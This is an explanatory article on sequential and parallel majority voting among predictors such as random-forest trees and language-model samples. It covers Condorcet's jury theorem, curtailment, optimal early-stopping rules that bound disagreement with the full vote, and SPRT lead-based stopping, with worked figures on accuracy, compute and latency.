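# Sequential and parallel voting among independent predictors: latency, compute cost and accuracy

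## Two ways to poll a set of predictors

Voting among predictors combines several fallible answers to the same question into one decision. A predictor is anything that answers a question, such as a trained classifier, one sampled run of a language model, a sensor or a juror. Suppose 11 predictors answer a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability 0.7. Under majority rule, each predictor gets one vote, and the answer with at least six votes wins.

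A user can collect those votes in two ways. In a parallel vote, the user starts all 11 predictors together, waits for every answer and counts the votes. In a sequential vote, the user asks one predictor at a time and decides after each answer whether to stop or ask another. A sequential vote therefore needs a stopping rule, which determines from the votes so far whether to stop and answer or continue. If the first five predictors all return "yes", few users would ask the other six.

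Which way is better depends on accuracy, compute cost and latency. Accuracy is the probability that an answer is right (p for a single predictor). Compute cost is the amount of computation used for prediction, measured by the number of predictors run unless another unit is stated. Latency is the time from asking the question to reaching a decision.

The example also assumes that the predictors' mistakes are independent given the true answer. If the right answer is "yes", for instance, knowing that one predictor got it right doesn't change the probability that the next one will. The accuracy of 0.7 must also hold whichever answer is true. Suppose 11 predictors return "yes" to every question, and "yes" is right 70% of the time. Each has an accuracy of 0.7, but a vote among all of them is exactly as accurate as a single predictor.

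### How accurate a majority is

With independent predictors of equal accuracy, the number of right answers among N follows a binomial distribution. For odd N the majority is right with probability

P(N) = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k predictors out of N. For three predictors at p = 0.7 the sum has two terms: all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, which makes 0.784. Five predictors give 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837. For 11 the sum runs from six right answers to eleven and comes to 0.922.

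| Predictors (N) | Accuracy of the majority | Gain from the last two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | – |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.053 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.037 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.027 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.021 |

The rise in the middle column is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem two premises, that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that they all have the same accuracy, above one half. Under these premises, the majority's accuracy increases with N, for odd N, and converges to 1. If each voter's accuracy is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls as N increases, so a single voter is the most accurate jury.

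Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the increase by adding voters two at a time. Two new votes can change the outcome only if the existing votes split as evenly as an odd number allows. Either the majority was wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right, or it was right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. Going from one predictor to three, the rescue has probability 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147 and the spoiling has probability 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063. The difference is the 0.084 in the table. In general, moving from 2m + 1 votes to 2m + 3 adds

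C(2m + 1, m) · (p(1 − p))ᵐ⁺¹ · (2p − 1),

which is positive whenever p exceeds one half. It also shrinks with each pair, because close splits become rarer as votes accumulate. At p = 0.7 the ten predictors after the first raise accuracy by 22 percentage points; ten more, for a total of 21, would add only 5. A user who runs all 11 on every question is paying most of the bill for the small gains at the bottom of the table.

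Using an even number of voters is wasteful. If ties are broken by a coin toss, 12 predictors are exactly as accurate as 11. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled two answers per mathematics problem and settled ties in favour of the earlier one. They point out that such a vote cannot improve on the first answer.

In this example, no way of combining the 11 answers is more accurate than a plain count. Shteingart and colleagues show that majority rule has the lowest error of any rule if "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and the voters are independent and equally good. A sequential vote drawn from the same 11 predictors can at best equal the full vote's accuracy of 0.922, because it decides on the same evidence or less.

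The theorem's assumption of equal accuracy is easier to relax than its assumption of independence. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, note that the majority still converges on the right answer as long as the average accuracy stays above one half, but that the average alone does not determine how accurate a small group is. Three voters at 0.7 each produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time, whereas voters with accuracies of 1, 1 and 0.1 have the same average and a majority that is always right. Independence can fail even when voters never communicate, because they may share misleading evidence. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, recall that when votes are correlated, a larger jury can be less accurate than a smaller one.

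The formula also treats p as given, though a user with a fixed budget can often choose better predictors instead of more of them. Arrhenius and Markström model a committee whose members start with an accuracy of 0.5 and improve at a constant rate over time. If one member has enough time to reach 0.8, three members with a third of that time each reach only 0.6. Their majority is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 80% for the single member.

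### Why cost and latency part ways

Suppose each of the 11 predictors takes one unit of time and one unit of compute. A parallel vote then has a latency of 1 and uses 11 units of compute. A sequential vote that stops after asking B predictors has a latency of B and uses B units of compute, so it is slower than the parallel vote unless it stops after the first answer. If it stops after two answers, for example, it takes twice as long as the parallel vote but uses less than a fifth of the compute.

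This arithmetic assumes 11 free machines. With four, the parallel vote needs three rounds (four predictors, four more, then three). With one, it takes 11 units and loses its advantage, because the predictors have to run one at a time. In *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, Kalman and Moscovich (2026) have low-power devices and spam filters in mind, and they measure "speed-up" by the number of models a classifier avoids running. That is a fair measure of time on a single processor, but on a large cluster it measures only the compute saved.

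Predictors rarely take the same time to run. A sequential vote takes the sum of the run times of the predictors it polls, while a parallel vote takes as long as its slowest predictor. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) makes the same observation about language models, where the longest generation in a parallel batch determines the batch's latency.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, measured how far latency and compute can diverge. They ran a language model with 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. The model either wrote a single long chain of reasoning or wrote many shorter solutions in parallel and took a majority vote. To reach about 83% accuracy, the single chain needed roughly one-ninth as many tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one after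 another), but the vote finished 1.6 times sooner.

When few requests are running at once, a processor spends most of each step fetching the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve many solutions. Going from one solution to 16 raised accuracy by nearly ten points and added almost no latency. At 64, the solutions' stored context began to slow the machine, and accuracy hardly changed. Extra parallel predictors can therefore add almost no latency up to a point that depends on the machine, but they still use several times as many tokens.

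Yang and colleagues count the dollar cost of every model call, including any call used to pick the winner. Counting votes requires no such call. When they applied different selection rules to the same sets of mathematics answers, a model acting as judge produced 186 correct submissions out of 292 and a three-way vote produced 182, but leaving out the judge cut the cost by 12–21%. Some users may find four extra correct answers worth the added cost, but a comparison that counts only the answers generated would leave out the cost of judging them.

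### Two other meanings of "sequential"

The long chain in the experiment by Wang and colleagues is called "sequential scaling", but it is one predictor thinking for longer, not a sequential vote. Recent work on language models mostly uses "sequential" in this sense, or for refinement, in which a model revises its own earlier answer. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared chains that build on previous attempts with independent parallel samples, using five open models and three benchmarks. At equal compute, the chains were more accurate in 95.6% of configurations.

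That result has little bearing on polling predictors in turn. An answer that starts from an earlier answer is not an independent vote, so the binomial formula does not apply, and revision can lower accuracy as well as raise it. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy as (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model with p = 0.7 that repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones loses one percentage point. In their measurements, revision raised the score of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 76.7% to 80.0% on competition mathematics, but regular self-review lowered it from 48.7% to 34.4% on multi-step tasks in simulated apps.

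Boosting is an older source of confusion. scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, a chapter in the machine-learning library's user guide, describes the best-known version, AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995. AdaBoost trains a series of weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing. After each round, it puts more weight on the training examples that the classifiers so far got wrong, so the next classifier concentrates on those. The classifiers must therefore be trained in order, but once trained they can all run at the same time on a new question, and their outputs are combined in one weighted vote.

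In a sequential vote, by contrast, the predictors exist before the vote begins, and each answers without seeing the others' answers. Earlier answers affect only the user's decision whether to ask another predictor.

### Disagreeing with the full vote and being wrong

A sequential vote that stops early can go wrong in two senses. It can return a different answer from the one all 11 predictors would have given, and it can return a false answer. The probability of a different answer is the disagreement rate. A simple inequality, which Kalman and Moscovich use to justify their method, ties it to the error rate:

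error after early stopping ≤ error of the full vote + disagreement rate.

The bound holds because, if the early answer is wrong, either the full vote is also wrong or the two answers differ. This does not require the predictors to be independent or equally accurate, so the bound still holds when Condorcet's assumptions fail.

The bound is usually loose because the early answer is sometimes right when the full vote is wrong. In the running example, suppose we stop after three predictors and go with their majority. The error is then 0.216, against 0.078 for the full vote. The early answer is wrong and the full vote right with probability 0.167, and the reverse happens with probability 0.029, for a disagreement rate of 0.197. The bound on the error is therefore 0.275, which exceeds the actual error by twice the probability that only the early answer is right.

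Kalman and Moscovich argue for controlling the disagreement rate rather than the error rate because the error of the early-stopped vote depends heavily on the error of the full ensemble, which a stopping rule cannot change. A user can also estimate the disagreement rate from the votes alone, without knowing any correct answers. Stopping rules differ in which rate they control. Curtailment, which stops once the remaining votes cannot change the result, has a disagreement rate of zero. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) targets the error rate directly and does not need a full vote for comparison.

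How much a given disagreement rate reduces accuracy depends on how accurate the full vote is. Kalman and Moscovich trained random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that vote, with 101 trees each, and computed stopping rules that would differ from the whole forest on 0.1% of inputs. On a dataset of skin and non-skin colours, the full forest erred on 0.04% of inputs and the early-stopped forest on 0.12%. The full forest was almost always right, so almost every disagreement was a new mistake, and the 0.1% tolerance was much too loose. On a diabetes dataset, where the same tolerance was strict, the error rate barely changed, from 14.17% to 14.16%. Early stopping tends to disagree with the full vote where the trees are closely split. On hard questions a closely split forest is often wrong too, so the errors that early stopping introduces and the errors it corrects roughly cancel.

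## Stopping early in an ensemble of fixed size

With 11 predictors, curtailment ends the poll as soon as one answer has six votes. The early answer matches the full vote on every question, even if the predictors share errors or differ in accuracy. Herrmann and Szatrowski (1981), in *Curtailed Sampling for Case-Control Studies*, proposed curtailment for medical studies that match each patient with a similar healthy person. They note that a curtailed test is as likely to detect a real effect as a fixed-sample test and never needs a larger sample.

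### How much curtailment saves

Polling ends at vote t if that vote is the sixth for its side. The t − 1 votes before it must then include exactly five for the same side, in any order. Either the right or the wrong answer can get to six first, so the probability of stopping at vote t is

P(stop at t) = C(t − 1, 5) · [p⁶(1 − p)ᵗ⁻⁶ + (1 − p)⁶pᵗ⁻⁶], for t from 6 to 11.

| Votes at the stop | Score | Probability (p = 0.7) | Chance that the answer is right |
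|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.118 | 0.994 |
| 7 | 6–1 | 0.215 | 0.986 |
| 8 | 6–2 | 0.230 | 0.967 |
| 9 | 6–3 | 0.192 | 0.927 |
| 10 | 6–4 | 0.142 | 0.845 |
| 11 | 6–5 | 0.103 | 0.700 |

The expected number of votes is 8.33, so curtailment uses 24% fewer predictors on average and leaves the accuracy at 0.922. The longest polls give the least reliable answers. A poll that reaches the eleventh vote is tied 5–5, so the first ten votes cancel out and the last one decides the result, which is then correct with probability 0.7, the accuracy of a single predictor.

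Stopping early always saves less than half of the predictor runs. In an ensemble of 11, one side needs six votes to win, so the user runs at least six predictors and saves at most five, or 45%. For any odd N, the largest possible saving is (N − 1)/(2N). The saving is smaller when predictors are less accurate. Each right vote takes 1/p polls on average, so a large ensemble needs about N/(2p) polls to form a right majority, and the saving approaches 1 − 1/(2p). That is 29% at p = 0.7 and 44% at p = 0.9. Herrmann and Szatrowski later derived large-sample formulas for the saving and compared them with exact values in *Small Sample Properties of Asymptotic Formulas for Expected Sample Size Savings* (1982).

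Soto, Suárez and Martínez-Muñoz (2016), in *An urn model for majority voting in classification ensembles*, measured how many trees curtailment runs in random forests of 101 trees on 21 classification problems. The average for each problem ranged from 51.0 to 76.6 trees. The lowest average came from a dataset of mushrooms on which the trees hardly ever disagreed. Curtailment still had to run 51 trees there, although a single tree would have given the whole forest's answer about 99.9% of the time.

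An ensemble can reach a majority quickly and still be inaccurate. If all 11 predictors answer "yes" to every question, curtailment always stops after six votes, the fewest possible, even when the correct answer is "no".

Polling in sequence takes 8.33 units of time on average, compared with 1 for the parallel vote. Since no poll can end before the sixth vote, the first six predictors can run together, and the rest can then run one at a time until the result is decided. This reduces the expected latency to 3.33 units and uses the same amount of compute as polling in sequence.

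Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, polled nine language models from seven companies in this way, starting with five at once. Their questions, from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, often had more than two possible answers. In that case, the rule is to stop when the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than the number of votes left. Four votes out of nine can be enough. If the first seven votes split 4–1–1–1, no other answer can get more than three votes.

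With the models in random order, curtailment ran an average of 6.32 of the nine models and kept the full vote's accuracy of 87.0%. Always stopping after five random models gave 85.6%. Curtailment closed this gap with an average of 1.32 more models per question because it ran extra models only when the first five had not decided the vote.

Curtailment also shortened the wait. On a set of algebra problems, running all nine models in parallel took 26.3 seconds per question, while the curtailed vote took 19.0 seconds, even though it sometimes needed several rounds. The parallel vote had to wait for the slowest model, which the curtailed vote often never started. A parallel vote that returned as soon as the result was certain would spend less time waiting for slow models.

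In one table, Liu and colleagues count seven questions from GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, on which the early answer was wrong and the full vote would have been right. This cannot happen under curtailment, so either those stops broke the rule or the comparison used fresh answers from the models. Early stopping and the full vote have the same overall accuracy on GPQA, 70.2%.

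### Allowing a small disagreement rate

Suppose 19 of the first 20 trees in a forest of 101 vote "yes". Curtailment needs at least 32 more trees to confirm a result that is hardly in doubt. Kalman and Moscovich therefore let the user set a tolerance α for the disagreement rate and look for the stopping rule that runs the fewest predictors on average within that tolerance.

The state of a poll is (i, j), where i is the number of votes seen and j is the number of "yes" votes among them. After the 20 trees above, the state is (20, 19). A stopping rule gives each state a probability of stopping, usually 0 or 1. When polling stops, the current majority is the answer.

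The method requires the user to poll the predictors in random order. Suppose that n of the N predictors would answer "yes" if the user ran them all. The user does not know n, but for a given question it is a fixed number, and the first i votes are a random sample from the N, like cards from a shuffled pack. From state (i, j) there are n − j "yes" votes left among N − i predictors, so the next vote is "yes" with probability (n − j)/(N − i). The probability that exactly j of the first i votes are "yes" follows the hypergeometric distribution:

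H(i, j; n) = C(n, j) · C(N − n, i − j) / C(N, i).

For example, suppose that six of the 11 predictors would answer "yes" and five would answer "no". In a random order, the first four all answer "no" with probability 5/11 · 4/10 · 3/9 · 2/8, or 1.5%, and the first five all do so with probability 0.2%. If the tolerance is 1%, stopping when the first four votes match is too lax for this question, and waiting for five is stricter than necessary. A randomised rule that stops on four matching votes 60% of the time, and always on five, has a disagreement rate of almost exactly 1%.

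This calculation does not depend on why the predictors vote as they do. They may have learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, but this affects the prediction of the full vote only through the number n. The random order is the only source of chance, so the predictors need not be independent, but each predictor's answer must not depend on when the user requests it. The guarantee covers only agreement with the full vote, so if shared errors make the full vote wrong, the early vote will usually be wrong too.

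### Turning the search into a linear program

It is easy to compute the cost and disagreement rate of a given rule, but much harder to find the best rule. Polling reaches a state only if it has not stopped at an earlier one, so the probability of stopping after i votes involves a product of many unknown stopping probabilities. Kalman and Moscovich rewrote the problem in quadratic form, and a solver took about 33 hours on it for 15 predictors.

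A change of variables removes the products. The technique comes from Silva and colleagues, who used it for sequential tests on binary data. Take a state (i, j), and suppose that the votes come in an order that would lead through it if nobody stopped the poll. Let r(i, j) be the probability that the poll gets that far, s(i, j) the probability that it gets there and stops, and c(i, j) the probability that it gets there and continues. Then r = s + c. If j of the first i + 1 votes are "yes", all orders of those votes are equally likely, so the latest vote is a "yes" with probability j/(i + 1). This links each state to the two states that can precede it:

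r(i + 1, j) = j/(i + 1) · c(i, j − 1) + (i + 1 − j)/(i + 1) · c(i, j).

The unknown n has disappeared from the equation, and no unknown multiplies another. For any given n, the actual probability of stopping at (i, j) is s(i, j) · H(i, j; n), where the second factor is a known constant. The expected number of votes is

E(votes) = Σ i · s(i, j) · H(i, j; n), summed over all states,

and the disagreement rate is the sum of s(i, j) · H(i, j; n) over the states where the current majority differs from the full vote's. Every formula is now linear, which makes the problem a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The 15-predictor case takes less than a second in this form, and ensembles of up to 100 predictors take less than a minute. Dividing s by r then gives the stopping probability for each state.

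### What to assume about the final count

The program must still handle n, which the user learns only by running every predictor. Kalman and Moscovich offer three versions of the program.

The minimax version keeps the disagreement rate within α for every n and minimises the largest expected number of votes over all n. The user has to supply only N and α. For the minimean version, the user also estimates how often each n occurs, for instance from a calibration set, and the program minimises the average number of votes while holding the average disagreement rate to α. The minimixed version also minimises the average number of votes, but keeps the disagreement rate within α for every n. Kalman and Moscovich prove that any rule disagrees most often at the closest splits, so it is enough to check this limit there (at 5–6 and 6–5 for 11 predictors).

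A limit on the average disagreement rate is much looser than a worst-case limit. A forest of 101 trees might be unanimous on 998 of every 1,000 inputs and split 51–50 on the other two. A rule that always stops after one tree would disagree with the forest on about one of those two, so the average disagreement rate would be 0.1%. A minimean rule with α = 0.1% could therefore run one tree on every input, even though that tree would predict the forest's vote on the two hard inputs no better than chance.

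The minimixed version does not allow this. On an input that splits 51–50, the probability that the first nine trees all vote for the minority class is 0.12%, and for the first ten it is 0.05%. A rule that keeps the probability of disagreeing with the full forest within 0.1% on every input therefore cannot always stop after nine matching votes. It has to run about ten trees even when the whole forest is unanimous, so it can save at most about 90% of the tree evaluations.

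Kalman and Moscovich computed minimax rules for every ensemble size from 11 to 121, as well as minimean and minimixed rules that treat all values of n as equally likely. These optimal rules share a simple form. At the first step where stopping is possible, the poll stops only if the votes are unanimous, and then only with some probability. At every later step, it stops for certain if the number of "yes" votes is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. A user can store the rule as a short table of thresholds. With α = 0 the rule becomes curtailment, which for 101 trees means stopping when one side has 51 votes. As α grows, the thresholds move closer together and polls end sooner.

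### Results on random forests

Kalman and Moscovich tested the rules on 27 datasets. Eight were large ones from the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository, with between 58,000 and 581,000 records, and 19 came from an existing benchmark. They trained each forest on 70% of the records, used 20% for calibration and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. For the eight main datasets, the calibrated minimean rule with a tolerance of 0.1% gave these results:

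| Dataset | Trees run, of 101 | Error of the full forest | Error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (survival after nine days) | 1.0 | 7.39% | 7.46% |
| Shuttle (type of landing control) | 1.0 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| Skin (skin or non-skin colour) | 1.2 | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Income (above or below $50,000) | 7.2 | 4.52% | 4.54% |
| Ground Cover (forest type) | 13.2 | 4.05% | 4.07% |
| Diabetes | 16.7 | 14.17% | 14.16% |
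| Hospitalization (readmission) | 58.2 | 35.90% | 35.90% |
| Dota2 (winner of a computer game) | 72.0 | 42.43% | 42.43% |

The share of trees run ranges from about 1% to 71% because the votes are distributed differently across datasets. On most datasets, nearly all the trees agree about any given input, so n is close to 0 or 101, and with calibration the first few votes are enough to show which. On Dota2, the trees predict the winner of a match from the characters each team chose, which is weak evidence. Their votes tend to split almost evenly, so the first few reveal little about the rest. The hospital data have a similar pattern.

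Close agreement among the trees does not guarantee a low error rate. On the Sepsis data, 92.6% of the records have the more common outcome, so a classifier that always predicted it would be wrong on about 7.4% of them, nearly the same as the forest's 7.39%. Nearly all the trees vote for that outcome, so the forest needs very little compute to make a prediction.

Worst-case guarantees require evaluating more trees. At the same tolerance, the minimax rule often cut the number of trees by 70–90%, compared with 80–99% for the calibrated minimean rule. Without calibration data, users can run the minimean rule by assuming that every n is equally likely. For most of the forests, this assumption overstated how often close splits occur, so the rule stopped later than necessary. It stopped too early for Dota2 and the hospital data because the assumption overstated how much each vote reveals about the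 others.

The running example, with 11 independent predictors at p = 0.7, is closer to Dota2 than to Skin. All 11 agree on only 2% of questions, and the most common splits are 8–3 and 7–4. A user who wants to stay close to the full vote is unlikely to save 90% of the compute here.

Early stopping tripled the error on the Skin data because the rule ran so few trees that it practically replaced the forest with a single tree. The error on the Shuttle data rose by two-fifths for the same reason. A tolerance of 0.004% would guarantee that the Skin forest's error rose by no more than a tenth.

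Disagreements with the full vote reduce accuracy much less on closely split inputs, where the full vote is often wrong too. Hernández-Lobato, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2012), in *On the Independence of the Individual Predictions in Parallel Randomized Ensembles*, used a statistical test to find inputs on which the votes of 1,000 trees were compatible with an even split. On Pima, another diabetes dataset, these inputs made up 26% of the test cases, and the forest was wrong on 49.8% of them, compared with 22.5% of the rest.

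### Earlier rules and their assumptions

Hernández-Lobato, Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez (2009), in *Statistical Instance-Based Pruning in Ensembles of Independent Classifiers*, predict the full vote from a partial count. They stop polling when the probability that the remaining votes will not change the current majority exceeds a set confidence level. They call the method instance-based pruning because the number of classifiers it runs depends on the instance, or input.

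The probability comes from a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one "yes" ball and one "no" ball, and each vote adds a ball of its own kind. After a "yes" votes and b "no" votes, the next vote is "yes" with probability (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). Each remaining vote is forecast by drawing a ball and returning it with another of the same kind. This amounts to assuming that every final count of "yes" votes from 0 to N is equally likely before the poll begins.

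If the first four of 11 predictors all vote "yes", the "no" side can win only by taking at least six of the remaining seven votes, which has a probability of 0.76% under the urn model. At a confidence level of 99%, polling therefore stops at 4–0. It also stops at 5–1 (again 0.76%), but not at 3–0 (3.0%) or 4–1 (4.0%). If each predictor is right 70% of the time, this rule runs 7.30 predictors on average, about one fewer than curtailment. Its answer differs from the full vote's on 0.52% of questions, and its accuracy is 0.919, compared with 0.922 for the full vote.

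With 101 trees and the same confidence level, voting can stop after six matching votes at the earliest, or later when eight of nine or ten of twelve votes agree. In *A double pruning algorithm for classification ensembles*, Soto, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues (2010) applied the rule to 12 two-class problems, using ensembles built by bagging, which trains each tree on a different random resample of the data. The average number of trees polled ranged from 6.1 to 21.1, and the error rates hardly changed. On a sonar dataset, for instance, the error was 25.0% with early stopping and 25.1% without.

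The same experiments show why the trees must vote in random order. When Soto and colleagues (2010) put the most useful trees first, the early votes no longer represented the whole ensemble. On the sonar data, the error of the early-stopped vote fell to 23.6%, below the full vote's 25.1%. Two votes whose error rates differ by 1.5 points must disagree on at least 1.5% of inputs, so the rule exceeded its 1% tolerance for disagreement, even though accuracy improved.

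The assumption that every final count is equally likely poorly describes most forests. In 2016, Soto and colleagues replaced it with a distribution learned from the training data. Each tree in a forest trains on a random resample that leaves some records out, so the trees that did not train on a record can vote on it as if it were new. Counting those votes for every record shows how often each vote split occurs. Soto and colleagues also proved that their formula reduces to that of the 2009 rule when all counts are equally likely.

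On a dataset of congressional votes, the 2009 rule ran 8.8 trees on average and disagreed with the full forest on 0.1% of inputs, well below the permitted 1%. Using the learned distribution reduced the average to 4.1 trees but raised the disagreement rate to 1.0% and the error from 4.12% to 4.30%. On the sonar data, where all splits were about equally common, the two rules performed almost identically. The learned distribution also made it possible to estimate the average number of trees before deployment, to within 2.4 trees on every dataset.

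*Adaptive Random Forest* (Schwing, Zach and colleagues, 2011) uses confidence intervals to decide when enough trees have voted. It models the votes so far as independent draws from a binomial distribution, or a multinomial one if there are more than two classes, and stops when the evidence for one class is strong enough. A single parameter sets the balance between speed and accuracy, and users can change it without retraining the forest.

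The 2012 experiments by Hernández-Lobato and colleagues suggest that the trees of a random forest can be treated as independent when they vote on a single case. In forests trained on breast-cancer data, pairs of trees gave particular combinations of answers to the same case as often as expected under independence, up to sampling noise. The trees' errors were strongly dependent across different cases, because some cases are hard for all the trees, but a stopping rule deals with one case at a time. Kalman and Moscovich object more broadly that the trees are not independent because they share training data, but in their supplement they accept independence for a given input and a given training set. They say it fails in ensembles such as pruned forests, where someone has removed trees or branches for being redundant, so that whether one tree remains depends on the others.

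A binomial model also estimates something slightly different from what the user wants to know. It estimates what share of an endless supply of trees would vote "yes", rather than how the 101 trees at hand would vote. Both the 2016 urn model and the 2026 method use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for how many votes are left.

Kalman and Moscovich added the optimisation. The urn rules test each stop separately, allowing polling to stop wherever the estimated risk of a reversal is below 1%. Many polls continue until the result is certain, so the overall disagreement rate is well below the tolerance. In the example with 11 predictors, it would be only 0.45% even if all final counts were equally likely. The linear program instead applies the tolerance to the combined risk across all states and allows risk where it saves the most votes.

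Unlike the urn rules, the optimisation can also enforce the limit for every n. If the 11 predictors split 6–5, the rule that stops at 4–0 and 5–1 contradicts the full vote with probability 2.4%, although its nominal confidence is 99%. Kalman and Moscovich compared their rules with the binomial method of Schwing and colleagues but not with the urn rules, so it is unclear how many trees the optimisation saves over a well-calibrated urn rule.

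### Where the optimal rules do not apply

The 2026 method covers ensembles with two possible answers and equally weighted votes. Kalman and Moscovich expect it could extend to more classes or to weighted votes, but have not worked out either case. For several classes, a user can use the urn model instead. Martínez-Muñoz, Hernández-Lobato and Suárez (2009), in *Statistical Instance-Based Ensemble Pruning for Multi-class Problems*, found ways to keep the table of stopping points manageable as the number of classes grows. They report classification 2 to 10 times faster with no significant change in accuracy, though their rule has not been proved optimal.

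The method also assumes that the ensemble counts votes. Some widely used software, including scikit-learn, instead averages the trees' class probabilities, so in principle a few very confident trees can outweigh a majority. But when Kalman and Moscovich rounded every tree's probability to a plain vote, the forest's answers stayed the same on all 27 datasets. On 26 of them, almost every tree already gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1. These forests used scikit-learn's default settings, and trees that give more intermediate probabilities could behave differently.

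In *Dynamic Decision Tree Ensembles for Energy-Efficient Inference on IoT Edge Nodes* (2023), Daghero and colleagues proposed heuristic stopping rules for ensembles that do average probabilities. The ensemble stops when the gap between the two most probable classes, accumulated over all the trees run so far, is large enough. These rules offer no guarantee about the disagreement rate. Daghero and colleagues also warn that on small devices, the overhead of checking after every tree can exceed the savings from skipping trees. The vote-counting rules largely avoid this problem because each check is a single look-up in a stored table.

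Kalman and Moscovich leave ensembles of 1,000 or more predictors to future work because the solving time grows steeply with the size of the ensemble. They also expect early stopping to save less in pruned forests, because pruning removes trees that tend to vote alike, and early stopping saves most when many trees vote alike.

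## Stopping when one answer leads by a set margin

Curtailment and the rules that relax it are based on forecasting how a fixed ensemble would vote. Often there is no fixed ensemble, because a user can keep sampling a language model, or a volunteer-computing project, which borrows idle time on strangers' computers, can keep sending the same job to new machines. Voting should then stop when the votes so far make one answer likely enough to be right. If the predictors are independent and equally accurate, the best rule is to stop as soon as one answer leads the other by a set number of votes, k.

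### From a likelihood ratio to a lead

The margin rule is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The SPRT decides between two hypotheses while observations arrive one at a time. After each observation, the user computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data so far under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, defines the test by two thresholds, A below one and B above one. The user keeps sampling while the ratio is between A and B, accepts the first hypothesis once it reaches B, and accepts the second once it falls to A.

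For a vote, the hypotheses are that the right answer is "yes" and that it is "no". Under the first, each vote is "yes" with probability p, and under the second with probability 1 − p. After a "yes" votes and b "no" votes, the likelihood ratio is

pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ / ((1 − p)ᵃpᵇ) = (p/(1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

The ratio depends only on the lead, a − b, and not on the order or total number of votes. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the thresholds are reciprocals (A = 1/B), and the poll stops when the lead in either direction reaches ln B / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up to a whole number k. At p = 0.7, each additional vote of lead multiplies the ratio by 7/3, so a user who wants odds of at least ten to one stops at a lead of three, where the ratio is 12.7.

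A score of 106–100 is then as convincing as 6–0, because a hundred votes on each side cancel out. *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation* (Brun, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) uses this example to explain the rule. Such a close score may have been very unlikely beforehand, but it was equally unlikely whichever answer is correct, so the closeness does not help to choose between them.

### Accuracy and expected votes

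The right answer's lead is the number of right votes minus the number of wrong votes. It starts at zero, and each vote raises it by one with probability p or lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players start with k coins each and bet one coin per round until one of them has none left.

Let u(i) be the probability that the right answer wins from a lead of i. The next vote changes the lead to i + 1 or i − 1, so u(i) = p · u(i + 1) + (1 − p) · u(i − 1). Rearranging gives

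u(i + 1) − u(i) = ρ · (u(i) − u(i − 1)), where ρ = (1 − p)/p.

Each step up adds ρ times as much to the chance of winning as the step below it. There are 2k steps between u(−k) = 0 and u(k) = 1, and a poll starts after the first k of them. The accuracy P is therefore the sum of the first k terms of a geometric series divided by the sum of all 2k:

P = (1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ²ᵏ) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The expected number of votes follows from Wald's equation. If independent steps have the same average size, the expected total is the expected number of steps times that average. This needs a proof, because here the number of steps depends on how the steps turn out. The argument in *The sequential probability ratio test* is that the decision to take the tenth vote, say, depends only on the first nine, so the tenth vote has its usual average whenever it occurs. One vote changes the lead by p − (1 −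 p) = 2p − 1 on average. The final lead is k with probability P and −k otherwise, which averages k(2P − 1). Hence

E(votes) = k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1).

In most applications of the SPRT, the last observation can carry the ratio past a threshold, and Wald's error formulas are then only bounds. A vote always changes the ratio by the same factor, so the ratio lands exactly on the threshold and both formulas above are exact. At p = 0.7 they give:

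| Lead required (k) | Accuracy | Votes on average | Total cost if an error costs 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.00 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 3.45 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.41 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 9.35 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 12.14 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 14.82 | 15.4 |

Stopping at a lead of three is slightly more accurate than the full vote of 11 (92.7% against 92.2%) and takes 6.41 votes on average, compared with 8.33 for curtailment. It can be more accurate than the full vote only because some polls run past 11 votes. With k = 3, 37% of polls end after three votes. Each further pair of votes leaves a poll undecided with probability 3p(1 − p) = 0.63, so 9.9% of polls need more than 11 votes and about 1% need more than 21.

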